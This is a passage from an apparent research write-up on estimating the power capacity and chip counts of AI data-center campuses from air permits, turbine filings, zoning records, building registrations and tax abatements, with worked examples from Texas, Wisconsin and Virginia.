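The calculation is then short:

- 349 MW × 0.77 = 269 MW of facility power
- 269 MW ÷ 1.2 = 224 MW of IT power
- 224,000 kW ÷ 2.09 kW = about 107,000 chips

Google will probably install its own AI chips, called TPUs, so the Nvidia rating is a stand-in. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The top ratio of 95% assumes two spare generators for each of the three buildings, because Virginia's regulator has observed that most data centers have two spares. The bottom ratio of 50% assumes a full duplicate set of generators. Power per chip ranges from 1.4 kW, the figure for the Atlanta site, to about 3.5 kW, which assumes a future chip rated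 at 2 kW.

| Assumption | Range | Number of chips | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power as a share of nameplate | 50% to 95% | 70,000 to 132,000 | 1.9 |
| Peak PUE | 1.4 to 1.1 | 92,000 to 117,000 | 1.3 |
| IT power per chip | 3.5 to 1.4 kW | 64,000 to 160,000 | 2.5 |
| All three at once | | 36,000 to 215,000 | 6.0 |

The power needed per chip affects the estimated chip count most. Estimating facility power doesn't require that figure. Redundancy affects that estimate most, and facility power could be anywhere from 175 to 332 MW depending on it. Peak PUE has the smallest effect on both estimates.

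The extremes in the bottom row are unlikely, because they require every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. The table leaves out a larger uncertainty, which is how much of the campus Google uses for AI. If Google used half of it for ordinary cloud computing, the number of AI chips would fall by half, and the difference could not be detected from a list of generators.

A chip count is a poor measure of computing power because a campus with fewer, more power-hungry chips may do more work than one with many older chips. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many H100s would match a site's performance. It multiplies the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, then divides by the figure for an H100, about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second.

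### When the generators don't match the load

All of this assumes that the generators can carry the whole data center. If they cover only part of it, the facility power from step 3 has to be divided by the share of the load that has backup:

- Facility power = backup capacity × (generators needed ÷ generators installed) ÷ share of load backed up

If Raspberry's generators covered only half the campus, its facility power would be 537 MW instead of 269 MW, and the chip count would also double. An air permit may not state what share of the campus the generators cover. Without that figure, the fleet gives only a rough minimum for the size of the site.

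Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that AI training can resume from a saved copy of the model after an outage, while a bank's payment system has to keep running. An operator may therefore provide backup power only for the network, the stored data and some of the cooling.

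Vantage's campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, may be such a case. According to The Daily Reporter (2026), the company applied for 45 diesel generators with a combined capacity of 87 MW for a site that will house OpenAI and Oracle. Business Insider's ratios would put the site's maximum demand at 44 to 70 MW. Epoch AI estimates 147 MW for each building at the two companies' campus in Abilene, Texas. The number of generators doesn't show whether Port Washington is a much smaller project or whether the generators cover only part of the load or an early phase.

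The method gives an estimate of zero when a developer builds a power plant for the site and buys no diesel generators, however large the campus is. Business Insider found at least 20 permits through the end of 2025 for power plants meant to serve data centers, and it calls its national total an undercount for this reason. It says xAI's complex in Memphis and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana are huge but appear far smaller in its data because they have few permitted diesel generators.

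The error is therefore systematic. It is largest for the biggest AI campuses, which many researchers most want to measure, and adding more permits to a national total won't average it out. Epoch AI handles this by checking the generator figures against other evidence, such as satellite images of the cooling equipment, company statements and, where available, chip counts.

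## What do permits for on-site gas turbines say?

For a campus with its own power plant, the plant's air permit is a better guide to size than the permits for the diesel generators. The turbines supply the everyday load, so their capacity must be related to what the computers and cooling use. A large plant also burns so much gas that its permit application includes its total yearly greenhouse gas emissions, from which a researcher can also calculate the megawatts.

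### What a turbine application adds

The equipment list gives the number and model of the turbines, but the listed output can vary for the same model. In Pennsylvania, KDI Wyalusing Power applied to install eight GE TM2500 turbines for a data center. PA Environment Daily (2025) lists them at 31 MW each, or 248 MW in all. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *Comment Response Document* (2025) gives up to 218 MW for all eight, or about 27 MW each. A SpaceX filing in Texas lists two versions of the TM2500, at 25.4 and 27.4 MW.

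Part of the difference probably comes from the weather. Manufacturers usually rate turbines at sea level and 15°C, and a turbine produces less in hot or thin air. The figure to use is the output at site conditions, preferably on a hot day, when the data center's cooling also needs the most power.

An application also shows whether the plant is simple-cycle or combined-cycle. A simple-cycle plant releases its hot exhaust unused, while a combined-cycle plant uses that heat to run a steam turbine, which raises output by roughly half without using more fuel. The steam turbine burns nothing, so it may not appear in a list of emission sources, and a reader who adds up only the gas turbines will then underestimate the plant's capacity.

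The usual pollution controls are catalysts for NOx and carbon monoxide, like those on the cleanest diesel generators. They hardly affect output, but their presence suggests that the plant will run year-round, because a turbine without them would quickly reach a NOx limit.

Some applications give start dates for each phase. Others leave them open, as SpaceX did by writing "TBD" for both construction and operation.

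Texas holds applicants to their equipment lists more firmly than Virginia does. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's air regulator, treats the equipment, production rates and emission rates in an application as enforceable parts of the permit, according to its *Executive Director's Response to Public Comment* on a plant near Amarillo. In Virginia's Gainesville permit, the ratings were only for information. TCEQ's one-page public summaries of applications, however, are not enforceable, and their figures can change during the review.

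### From heat input to megawatts

Heat input is the energy in the fuel that a turbine burns each hour, usually in millions of British thermal units (Btu). Agencies ask for it because emissions depend on the fuel burned. Converting it to electricity requires the heat rate, which is the heat a plant needs to generate one kilowatt-hour:

- Output in MW = heat input in million Btu per hour ÷ heat rate in million Btu per MWh

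A 2014 EPA permit covers two simple-cycle turbines of 165 MW each, with a heat rate of 11,707 Btu per kWh. Each turbine therefore burns about 1,932 million Btu of fuel an hour. If the permit had given only this heat input, a reader who assumed a combined-cycle plant with a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kWh would have calculated 276 MW per turbine instead of 165 MW.

The heat rate also gives the carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, because burning natural gas releases about 117 pounds (0.0585 US tons) of it for every million Btu. Apart from the EPA example, the heat rates in this table are typical round values:

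| Equipment | Heat rate, Btu per kWh | CO2, tons per MWh | Output from 1,000 million Btu an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine in the 2014 permit | 11,707 | 0.68 | 85 MW |
| Newer simple-cycle turbine | 9,500 | 0.56 | 105 MW |
| Gas engine | 8,500 | 0.50 | 118 MW |
| Combined-cycle plant | 7,000 | 0.41 | 143 MW |

Air permits normally use the higher heating value for a fuel's heat content, while turbine makers often quote the lower heating value, which is about 10% less for natural gas. Mixing the two causes an error of about 10%.

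### Checking GW Ranch against its tonnage

GW Ranch is a planned data-center campus in Pecos County, West Texas, with its own gas plant. Its developer, Pacifico Energy, describes its authorization as a 7.65 GW air permit. The public summary of the application, TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial*, lists emissions of 33,212,284.72 tons a year of CO2e (all greenhouse gases, converted to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect). It contains no figure in megawatts.

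For a gas plant, CO2e is nearly the same as carbon dioxide. In the *Preliminary Determination Summary* for another Texas permit, carbon dioxide makes up 99.9% of the total. The check therefore needs only two lines:

- 7,650 MW × 8,760 hours = 67.0 million MWh a year
- 33.2 million tons ÷ 67.0 million MWh = 0.496 tons per MWh

With the tonnage rounded to 33 million, the result is 0.49 tons. Either way, it falls between a combined-cycle plant and a newer simple-cycle turbine, so the claimed size is believable. If Pacifico had claimed 15 GW, the result would have been 0.25 tons, which is lower than any gas plant can achieve, and if it had claimed 3 GW, the result would have been 1.26 tons, which is higher than for coal.

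The calculation can also be reversed to estimate capacity from tonnage when a permit doesn't state the capacity. GW Ranch's 33.2 million tons would correspond to 5.5 GW if all its turbines were like those in the 2014 permit, or 9.3 GW if the whole plant were combined-cycle. Tonnage alone therefore gives the right order of magnitude, and knowing the type of plant narrows the range.

Gabriel Collins, a researcher at Rice University, calculated for The Texas Tribune that GW Ranch could burn 1 to 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day at full capacity. The permitted tonnage corresponds to about 1.5 billion cubic feet a day.

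These checks assume that the plant is allowed to run at full output all year. If a permit limits the hours, the formula has to use that lower number, and the same tonnage then means a larger plant. The checks also can't show whether anyone will build the plant, because the capacity and the tonnage both come from Pacifico.

### Project Matador's two tonnages

The Texas Tribune has published two very different figures for annual greenhouse gas emissions from Project Matador, a campus that the developer Fermi America plans near Amarillo. Its article on GW Ranch gives up to 24 million tons, while a later article gives more than 40 million tons for a campus needing up to 11,200 MW.

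TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial*, which covers the application Fermi filed in August 2025, lists 23,584,211.38 tons. TCEQ approved that permit in February 2026, and Sierra Club (2026) also cited more than 23 million tons in a statement on the day of the vote. So 24 million is the right figure for the permit Fermi holds.

The figure of 40 million tons almost certainly includes a later application. Fermi asked for about 5 GW more in March, according to the University of Houston Law Center, and the review that produced the figure covered projects seeking permits through April. Subtracting the approved 23.6 million tons leaves at least 16.4 million for the additional 5 GW, or about 0.37 tons per MWh, which is low but possible for a new combined-cycle plant.

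Sources also differ on the approved plant's capacity. E&E News' *Texas approves data center behemoth's massive gas power play* reports 93 turbines and more than 5 GW, and Sierra Club gives more than 5,100 MW, or about 55 MW per turbine. Fermi's own figure is 6 GW, according to Modern Power Systems' *Final clean air permit secured for world's second largest private power grid*.

The 5.1 GW figure may leave out the steam turbines, which would explain why it is lower than 6 GW. TCEQ's summary describes a combined-cycle plant, which should emit about 0.41 tons per MWh. At 5.1 GW, the permitted tonnage works out to 0.53 tons per MWh, which is too high for a combined-cycle plant but about right for gas turbines alone. At 6 GW, it works out to 0.45 tons per MWh, closer to the expected rate.

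### SpaceX's turbines near Brownsville

On September 8, 2026, SpaceX filed with TCEQ to install gas turbines beside the Port of Brownsville, about 13 miles west of its Starship launch pad. The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) obtained the filing, which lists two sets of equipment:

| Phase | Turbines | Output, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 6 GE TM2500 Gen 6 | 25.4 MW | 152.4 MW |
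| Temporary | 2 GE TM2500 Gen 8 | 27.4 MW | 54.8 MW |
| Temporary | 9 Mitsubishi FT8 | 27.1 MW | 243.9 MW |
| Temporary | 18 Solar SMT-130 | 16.48 MW | 296.6 MW |
| **All temporary units** | **35** | | **747.7 MW** |
| Permanent | 8 GE 7E | 88.56 MW | 708.5 MW |

The permanent turbines will replace the temporary ones, so adding both phases to get 1,456 MW would nearly double the plant's real size.

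The filing doesn't mention a data center. SpaceX described the business as power generation, but gave the site's primary industry code as 7374, which covers computer processing and data preparation. A federal industry code is weak evidence by itself, because the applicant chooses it and nobody needs it to calculate emissions. The code was accurate in this case. Two months after the filing, *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (Garcia, 2026) reported plans for a data center and power plant in the area. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) describes the turbine site as part of SpaceX's new data-center campus, and compares the mobile turbines to those that Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed for its Memphis-area sites.

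SpaceX capped NOx at 1.14 tons a year below the federal major-source threshold. If that threshold is the 250-ton PSD line, the cap is 248.86 tons. In a diesel permit, a cap like this usually means that the generators may run for only a few hours or days. Comparing SpaceX's cap with GW Ranch's limit shows that it need not mean the same here:

- GW Ranch: 2,830 tons of NOx ÷ 7,650 MW = 0.37 tons per MW
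- SpaceX: 249 tons of NOx ÷ 748 MW = 0.33 tons per MW

If SpaceX's turbines are as clean as GW Ranch's, which will have catalytic NOx controls, the whole fleet could run at full output for about 90% of the year. At the same emissions per megawatt, a developer could probably run at most a little under 700 MW all year and stay below 250 tons. SpaceX may have chosen the size of its plant as much to stay under that threshold as to meet the needs of the computers it will supply.

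Staying below the major-source threshold let SpaceX use a Texas standard permit, which has preset conditions. The application fee was $900. The University of Houston Law Center cites an estimate by the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, that about two dozen of some 130 proposed gas plants in Texas will use this kind of permit. In 2025 the group and Sierra Club challenged the state's use of these permits for plants that supply the grid. They argued that an annual emissions cap just below 250 tons doesn't make a plant a minor source unless the permit also limits running hours, or has rolling limits and monitoring strong enough to enforce the cap. If a court or EPA agreed, data-center plants with the same kind of permit might have to reapply as major sources, which would produce fuller public files.

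TCEQ issued SpaceX's permit in mid-November. It had just resumed approving data-center permits after a pause ordered by Governor Greg Abbott (Foxhall 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*).

The turbines may be only a small part of the power supply. SpaceX is also seeking an air permit for 4 GW of fuel cells to power the $24 billion data center, according to Walton (2026), in *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells*. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* (2026) gives their capacity as about 4.3 GW. Anyone who had read only the September filing would have missed more than 80% of the planned capacity.

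### Engines and fuel cells

Some developers use gas engines in place of turbines. They appear in permits as long lists of identical units. In Utah, Joule Capital Partners is seeking permits for six plants with 69 Caterpillar engines each, or 414 in all, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Company seeks permits for six gas power plants to run data center* (2026). The plants could emit up to 5.2 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The article doesn't give their capacity, but there are two ways to estimate it:

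- **From the tonnage:** 5.2 million tons ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ 0.50 tons per MWh = about 1.2 GW, or 2.9 MW per engine.
- **From the count:** The Texas Tribune reports that Misae Gas Power got a permit for 206 gas generators totaling 519 MW near San Antonio, or 2.5 MW each. At that size, 414 engines come to about 1.0 GW.

The estimate from the tonnage is probably a little high because gas engines let some methane through unburned, which adds to the greenhouse total without generating electricity. The estimate from the count depends on the engines having similar capacities, but Thomas's figures for two other Texas projects work out to 3.4 MW per engine at one and 20 MW at the other.

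Fuel cells turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They release very little NOx, so a NOx limit is almost useless for estimating their size, but they still produce carbon dioxide. The fuel cells planned for a 300 MW data center in Vineland, New Jersey, would emit more than 2 billion pounds (1 million tons) of it a year, according to WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*. That is 0.38 tons per MWh, slightly below the combined-cycle figure. At the same rate, SpaceX's 4 GW of fuel cells would emit about 13 million tons a year.

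A project in Shippingport, Pennsylvania, shows why a researcher needs the equipment list as well as the emissions tonnage. Aligned Data Centers planned up to three buildings there of more than 600,000 square feet each, with natural gas power on site, according to *Sprawling data center campus proposed next to old Bruce Mansfield power plant* (Troy, 2026). The air permit application had a public hearing on December 3, according to *As residents worry about emissions, proposed Shippingport data center seeks air quality* (Jad, 2026). "Natural gas power" could mean turbines, engines or fuel cells. A million tons of carbon dioxide a year would correspond to about 170 MW from the old simple-cycle turbine in the table, or 300 MW from Vineland's fuel cells.

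### Reviews of many permits

The largest review so far, by the Environmental Integrity Project, found 74 planned gas plants of at least 100 MW that would supply data centers directly, according to The Texas Tribune. Together they would have a capacity of about 143 GW and could emit nearly 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Texas accounts for 32 of the plants and 287 million tons of the emissions. The review ended in April 2026, and developers had proposed at least 11 more data centers by the time it was published.

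WIRED reviewed fewer sites, mainly those linked to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It found that gas projects for 11 campuses could emit more than 129 million tons a year, according to SEJ's *Gas-Fired Data Centers Could Emit More Greenhouse Gases Than Entire Nations* (2026). The two reviews probably cover some of the same plants, so their totals can't be added.

The tonnage check works on these totals too:

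| Plants | Capacity | CO2e, million tons a year | Tons per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW Ranch | 7.65 GW | 33.2 | 0.50 |
| Matador, approved permit, at Sierra Club's capacity | 5.1 GW | 23.6 | 0.53 |
| Matador, approved permit, at Fermi's capacity | 6 GW | 23.6 | 0.45 |
| Matador, with the later application | 11.2 GW | 40 | 0.41 |
| Environmental Integrity Project's 74 plants | 143 GW | 662 | 0.53 |

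At the 74 plants' average of 0.53 tons, WIRED's 129 million tons would correspond to about 28 GW, or 2.5 GW per campus.

Williams, a company that builds gas plants for Meta, has replied that actual emissions may be two-thirds lower than permitted emissions. This is possible for some plants, but they would have to generate, on average, only a third of what their permits allow. In the earlier example, a busy site with one spare for every four units generated 62% of what its permit allowed. Reaching a third would require something like twice as many turbines as the site needs and an average load of two-thirds of the maximum.

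The reply matters more for climate estimates than for capacity estimates. Permitted tonnage reflects the size of the equipment, which is what a researcher estimating capacity wants to know. Actual emissions would vary with how busy the computers were.

### Why turbine capacity and load differ

A plant with no grid connection needs spare units because the data center has no other source of power while a turbine is being repaired. The Vineland developer proposed 32 gas engines, five of them as backup, before it switched to fuel cells, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing*. The other 27 made up 84% of the total. Each spare takes up a bigger share of a plant's capacity when the turbines are large. If SpaceX keeps one of its eight permanent turbines in reserve, the other seven will supply 620 MW, and if it keeps two in reserve,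 the rest will supply 531 MW.

Permits also cover phases that may be built much later. Collins expects the large Texas projects to open about 100 MW at a time over several years, and some may never reach full size. When Matador received its permit, only six of its turbines had reached Texas, and they were still at the port of Houston. Thomas counts 24 GW of permitted on-site gas plants for data centers in Texas, of which about 3 GW is operating or under construction.

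A plant that can sell power to the grid may be larger than its data center needs. Permit filings often show whether a plant can do this. GW Ranch will have no grid connection, according to TCEQ's summary, and Pennsylvania's regulator said the same of the Wyalusing turbines. At those sites, any capacity beyond the load has to be for spares or later growth.

Turbine capacity can also be smaller than the load. The most common reason is that the grid supplies the rest, as at OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Abilene. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear reactors can also supply part of the load, but they don't appear among the turbines in an air permit because they burn no fuel. Fermi's plans for Matador include all three and would bring its private grid to nearly 17 GW.

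Sometimes the missing capacity is in another application. VoltaGrid has a permit for 709 MW of engines at a Texas campus for OpenAI, which Thomas puts at less than half of what the campus needs. A pending permit for 2.6 GW would replace the existing one, so adding the two would overstate the total.

A campus for Anthropic south of Dallas has a similar gap. Its developer, Nexus, has a permit for 24 engines totaling about 490 MW, but the planned supply is 1.6 GW. An application for up to 5.2 GW of turbines was still pending in mid-November. Until TCEQ approves more equipment, the campus can't legally draw more than about 490 MW from its gas plant, which Nexus told regulators would have no connection to any utility.

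## What do zoning filings and building permits add?

City and county zoning filings and building permits describe the buildings served by the fuel-burning equipment listed in air permits. They give floor area, site layout and the order of construction. They seldom give megawatts, so researchers who estimate power from them usually have to assume a number of watts per square foot.

### What each record discloses

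A rezoning application gives the acreage and often the maximum floor area and building height the developer wants approved, though the developer may build less. Some applicants also state how much power they need, usually because residents or board members ask. Rezoning hearings can also reveal that a project exists. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks such projects, describes finding some of them in stories by local reporters who had attended county meetings on zoning changes.

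A researcher can count the generator positions on a site plan and compare the count with the air permit. Some site plans also show construction phases. For each of two new Microsoft campuses, the Village of Mount Pleasant's *Plan Commission Agenda* (2026) lists 12 documents. They include a survey, architectural drawings and plans for water, parking, fencing and outdoor lighting, but no plan of the power supply.

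A planning commission may also reject a site plan. In June 2026, the commission in Allen Park, Michigan, rejected one for a 26 MW data center after postponing the vote three times (Cunningham, 2026, *Data center site plan denied in Allen Park*). In October, Van Buren Township, also in Michigan, approved a site plan for a 1 GW Google site. *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) describes that vote as the last major permitting hurdle before construction.

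Building permits normally list the address, the contractor, the floor area and the declared value of the work. Some cities publish a monthly list of them. The *Issued Commercial Building Permit Report* (2025) from the City of Milpitas, California, gives the applicant, address, issue date, construction value and a description of the work, even for a job as small as $15,000 of storage racks. The declared value of a data center usually leaves out the servers, which can cost more than the building.

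Electrical permits come closest to giving a capacity figure, because they cover transformers, which are rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA). Each MVA delivers at most 1 MW, so twenty 3 MVA transformers could carry no more than 60 MW, and less if some are spares. However, the utility often owns the largest transformers, and these may not appear in the data center's permits. Mechanical permits list cooling units, which give a separate check on capacity.

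A certificate of occupancy dates a building's completion, but it can be hard to find. A planner reports three certificates in Mount Pleasant's minutes for June 2023 without naming the buildings. "Completion" can also mean different things. The Village of Mount Pleasant says that nearly $1 billion of private construction, led by Microsoft's first data center, was complete in 2024, but Microsoft finished that data center in June 2026 (Lehr, 2026, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*). The village was probably counting the value of work done by the end of 2024. Even a finished building may be idle, and Microsoft (2026) warned residents that its construction dates don't indicate when a data center will operate.

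### Microsoft's file in Mount Pleasant

Microsoft is building an AI campus in Mount Pleasant, a village in southeastern Wisconsin, on land once meant for a Foxconn factory. The village's minutes give dates and floor areas for most of the project. The table lists these and press reports of the plans alongside the construction stages from Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* and its June 2026 presentation.

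| Date | Land | Filing | Floor area, sq ft | Stage of construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 90th Street | Early plans | 1.4 million | None; Microsoft had yet to buy the land |
| June 2023 | 90th Street | Master site plan | not in the minutes | Fencing; grading followed in July |
| Fall 2023 | 90th Street | Site plan for buildings | over 1.1 million | Foundations |
| July 2024 | County Road H | Site plan | 1.3 million | Site preparation followed in September |
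| August 2024 | Durand Avenue | Site plan, grading only | 2.0 million | Early grading planned for 2025 |
| November 2024 | Durand Avenue | Site plan, three main buildings | 3.2 million | Early grading planned for 2025 |
| January 2026 | Durand Avenue | Site plan, nine data centers | 5.2 million | Preliminary earthwork |
| January 2026 | International Drive | Site plan, six data centers | 3.5 million | Site clearing planned from summer 2026 |
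| October 2026 | Durand Avenue | Revised plan, fewer buildings | over 5.8 million | Foundations planned from summer 2026 |

The first figure for the size of Microsoft's Mount Pleasant campus was public before the company bought the land. BizTimes' *Microsoft plans to create $1 billion data center campus in Mount Pleasant* found 1.4 million square feet planned for a 315-acre parcel in the village's documents. The plan commission backed merging the existing parcels in May 2023 so that Microsoft could buy them as one, and began the process of deleting a planned road that crossed the site, according to the Village of Mount Pleasant's *Plan Commission Meeting Minutes* (2023). A researcher could watch for both steps elsewhere, because a very large building needs a very large undivided lot. The village took up the master site plan a month later. The project had reached foundations and footings by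 the time local officials approved more than 1.1 million square feet of buildings, according to the Wisconsin Technology Council.

An approved plan doesn't always give permission to build. The first Durand Avenue plan allowed only mass grading, according to the Village of Mount Pleasant's *Plan Commission Meeting Minutes* (2024), and Microsoft had to return with detailed site and architectural plans before it could get a building permit. Under the two plans of January 2026, Microsoft could move on to building permits for the nine data centers south of Highway 11 but needed another board vote for the six to the north, according to CBS 58's *Mount Pleasant leaders approve Microsoft lots*.

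Planned floor area on the Durand Avenue land nearly tripled in 26 months while the number of buildings fell, rose and fell again, so a count of buildings would have been a poor measure of growth. The August 2024 plan had six data-center buildings, two of them two stories high, according to BizTimes' *Microsoft gets approval for third portion of Mount Pleasant data center campus*. Three months later the Village of Mount Pleasant approved three main buildings with over 50% more floor area. Torres (2026), in *Microsoft proposes 15 more data centers in Mount Pleasant*, reports nine on the same 791 acres. The latest plan has fewer buildings but more than 5.8 million square feet, according to Casey (2026), in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*. That total is consistent with the Durand Avenue land, where the previous plan was for 5.2 million.

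The County Road H site shows how far construction can lag behind an approval. The Village of Mount Pleasant backed the site's detailed plan in July 2024, and crews began preparing the site that September. Epoch AI saw in satellite images that work paused in January 2025. Foundation work didn't start until November 2025. In March 2026 Microsoft expected to finish in early 2028, but by June it expected to finish in mid-2028.

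The most useful power figure came from a different kind of filing, an application to fill about nine acres of wetland at the 90th Street site. Microsoft's *Wetland Report* (2024), part of that application, describes a 26-acre substation pad and a substation able to support at least 752 MW. Having to explain why it needed the land gave Microsoft a reason to describe the substation. The utilities, not Microsoft, would own the equipment. One of them, American Transmission Company, filed its own site plan in July 2024 to expand another substation, and a search for Microsoft as the applicant would not find it.

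The 752 MW is the substation's capacity, not the data center's demand. Industrial Info gives 450 MW for the first facility and cites an estimate by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, of about 900 MW for the first two. The substation could therefore have two-thirds more capacity than the first facility needs.

The wetland application is less reliable about how Microsoft would use the site. It gives the purpose as cloud storage and computing, and mentions customers working from home and playing games, but the site became the first of Microsoft's Fairwater data centers, which are built for AI.

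The dollar values in the village's file add little information beyond the floor areas. Torres reports an estimated value of $7.97 billion for the 5.2 million square feet at Durand Avenue and $5.33 billion for the 3.5 million at International Drive. Both come to about $1,500 per square foot. Village staff probably multiplied floor area by a standard rate. If so, the values are not separate evidence of how much equipment the buildings will hold.

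### Texas registrations of building projects

Texas has a statewide record of large building projects. Owners register them with the Department of Licensing and Regulation, which reviews building designs for accessibility to people with disabilities. The online entries include floor area, estimated cost and planned dates, even for projects in counties that have no zoning.

One entry covers a building at OpenAI and Oracle's Abilene campus, which the developer Crusoe is constructing. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) gives these details:

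| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Project and facility | Project Plaid, Crusoe Building 3 |
| Registered | February 13, 2025 |
| Planned start and completion | March 21, 2025, to March 21, 2026 |
| Floor area | 484,960 sq ft |
| Estimated cost | $292 million |
| Owner | Crusoe Energy Systems |
| Tenant | Not assigned |

This entry covers only the shell. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation has a second entry for the interior of Building 3, with the same 484,960 square feet and a cost of $384 million. The two costs add up to $676 million, but adding the floor areas would count the building twice. Filtering by type of work doesn't prevent this double counting, because Building 3's interior is listed under "Renovation/Alteration" while Building 2's is listed under "New Construction".

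The entry for Building 2 also has a different project name, street address and owner (Abilene DC 1, LLC), but it lists the same contact person and phone number as Building 3's, so a researcher can connect the two. It mentions four data halls, which the entry for Building 3's shell does not.

The planned dates are weak evidence of progress. Work on the shell of Building 7 is planned to start on June 9, 2025, and finish on December 21, 2026. Work on the interior is planned to run from June 2, 2025, to June 2, 2026, so contractors would start fitting out the building a week before starting the shell and finish more than six months before the shell was complete. Someone may have entered a standard 12-month schedule for the interior.

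Estimated cost is no better a guide to power. Epoch AI assumes that construction costs $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including land and utility work but not servers. At that rate, Building 3's $676 million would pay for 56 MW, but Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW of facility power implies 105 MW of IT power at its default peak PUE of 1.4. The registered cost may leave out generators, chillers or other equipment that Crusoe buys separately. A slightly smaller Vantage building in Shackelford County (453,385 square feet) has a registered cost of $1.315 billion, according to Zabalist, a site that copies the state's entries. That is about $2,900 per square foot, twice the figure for Building 3, and would pay for 110 MW. The difference could as easily come from what each developer included in the cost as from the amount of power.

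### Tax abatements and Goodnight

In a tax-abatement agreement, a local government gives up part of a company's property tax for some years in return for investment. The company has to describe what it will build and how much it will spend. Haskell County, Texas, has a data-center agreement that covers servers, racks, backup generators and on-site generation. It excludes equipment already on the property when the agreement takes effect, so the developer has a strong reason to apply early.

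Crusoe's Goodnight project, in Armstrong County in the Texas Panhandle, followed that pattern. Cleanview dates the abatement documents to August 2024, nine months before construction began and 15 months before Google announced its Armstrong County campus. The documents included building designs that matched those at Abilene. Earlier versions described a $29 billion project in two phases, according to New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*. Amended filings added gas turbines and batteries but left out other details of the plan.

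Cleanview lists the campus at 1,030 MW and 3.46 million square feet. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center, including its servers, typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so the $29 billion investment would pay for about 970 MW, close to the listed capacity. An abatement is more useful for this check than a building registration because its investment figure can include the servers, which make up most of the cost.

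### Floor area as a measure of power

At 147 MW, Building 3 in Abilene has 303 watts of facility power per square foot of floor. Epoch AI considered six estimates of power per building there, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, or 287 to 392 watts per square foot.

For an older cloud building, the power figure is often missing and has to be assumed. The City of West Des Moines' *Staff Report Communication* (2023) concerns a Microsoft building in Iowa of about 245,000 square feet. Suppose it had 20 generators of 2.5 MW each, roughly the Virginia averages, and that facility power was 77% of their capacity, as at the five California sites:

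- 20 × 2.5 MW × 0.77 = 38.5 MW
- 38,500,000 W ÷ 245,000 sq ft = 157 watts per square foot

On those assumptions, the AI building uses about twice as much power per square foot. The table also lists other sites, including the earlier estimate for Google's Project Raspberry.

| Site | Facility power | Floor area, sq ft | Watts per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Des Moines, assumed cloud fleet | 38.5 MW | 245,000 | 157 |
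| Raspberry, from generators | 269 MW | 900,000 | 299 |
| Goodnight | 1,030 MW | 3.46 million | 298 |
| Abilene, one building | 147 MW | 484,960 | 303 |
| Mount Pleasant, first phase | 450 MW | 1.1 million | 409 |

Three of the four AI sites are close to 300 watts per square foot, but their agreement is weaker evidence for that figure than it seems. Raspberry's power is an estimate that depends on how many of its generators are spares. Goodnight's totals almost exactly match those of seven Abilene buildings, which would have 1,029 MW and 3.39 million square feet. If Crusoe copied the Abilene design, Goodnight's ratio isn't independent evidence. The directory Baxtel now lists six buildings at Goodnight totaling about 4.2 million square feet. If the campus still has 1,030 MW, its ratio falls to 246 watts per square foot.

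Mount Pleasant's ratio depends on which documents a researcher uses. The early plan of 1.4 million square feet would give 321 watts per square foot, and dividing the substation's 752 MW by the later figure of 1.1 million square feet would give 684. Measuring roofs from aerial photographs would understate the floor area and raise the ratio, because the site has a multi-story building.

For the 5.8 million square feet at Durand Avenue, the cloud ratio gives 0.9 GW, the Abilene ratio gives 1.8 GW and the ratio from the first Mount Pleasant phase gives 2.4 GW. Knowing that the buildings are for AI would rule out the lowest estimate, but a site plan may not include that information. The site's power use can also change after construction, because an operator can replace its servers with ones that use more power without adding floor area.

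Floor area is better for catching large errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for the Fairwater site in Wisconsin from its cooling equipment. That would be nearly 1,400 watts per square foot over the building's 1.1 million square feet. Epoch AI considered the estimate unrealistic for a building that size, and later learned that it had misidentified the type of cooling.

### Where the local file is thin

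Rezoning records don't cover projects built on land already zoned for their use. Microsoft's land for the 15 data centers was already zoned for industry, so the village voted only on site plans, according to FOX6's *Mount Pleasant advances Microsoft expansion project with little opposition*. In neighboring Caledonia, a 244-acre site that Microsoft proposed in 2025 did require a rezoning vote, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Caledonia Plan Commission Endorses Microsoft’s Third Wisconsin Data Center* (2025).

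Mount Pleasant's site-plan record for Microsoft's first site is fuller than the zoning code alone would produce, because the plan for the site's special tax district requires the village board to approve all building plans. In January 2024 Microsoft changed the façade and the position of some smaller buildings there. The changes went to a public meeting, although staff could normally have approved them, according to the Village of Mount Pleasant. Elsewhere, a by-right project may leave only a staff decision in a permit database, with no meeting minutes.

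Where Texas counties have no zoning power, state building registrations and county tax abatements provide some of the information that zoning filings would, as they do for Vantage's building in Shackelford County and for Goodnight.

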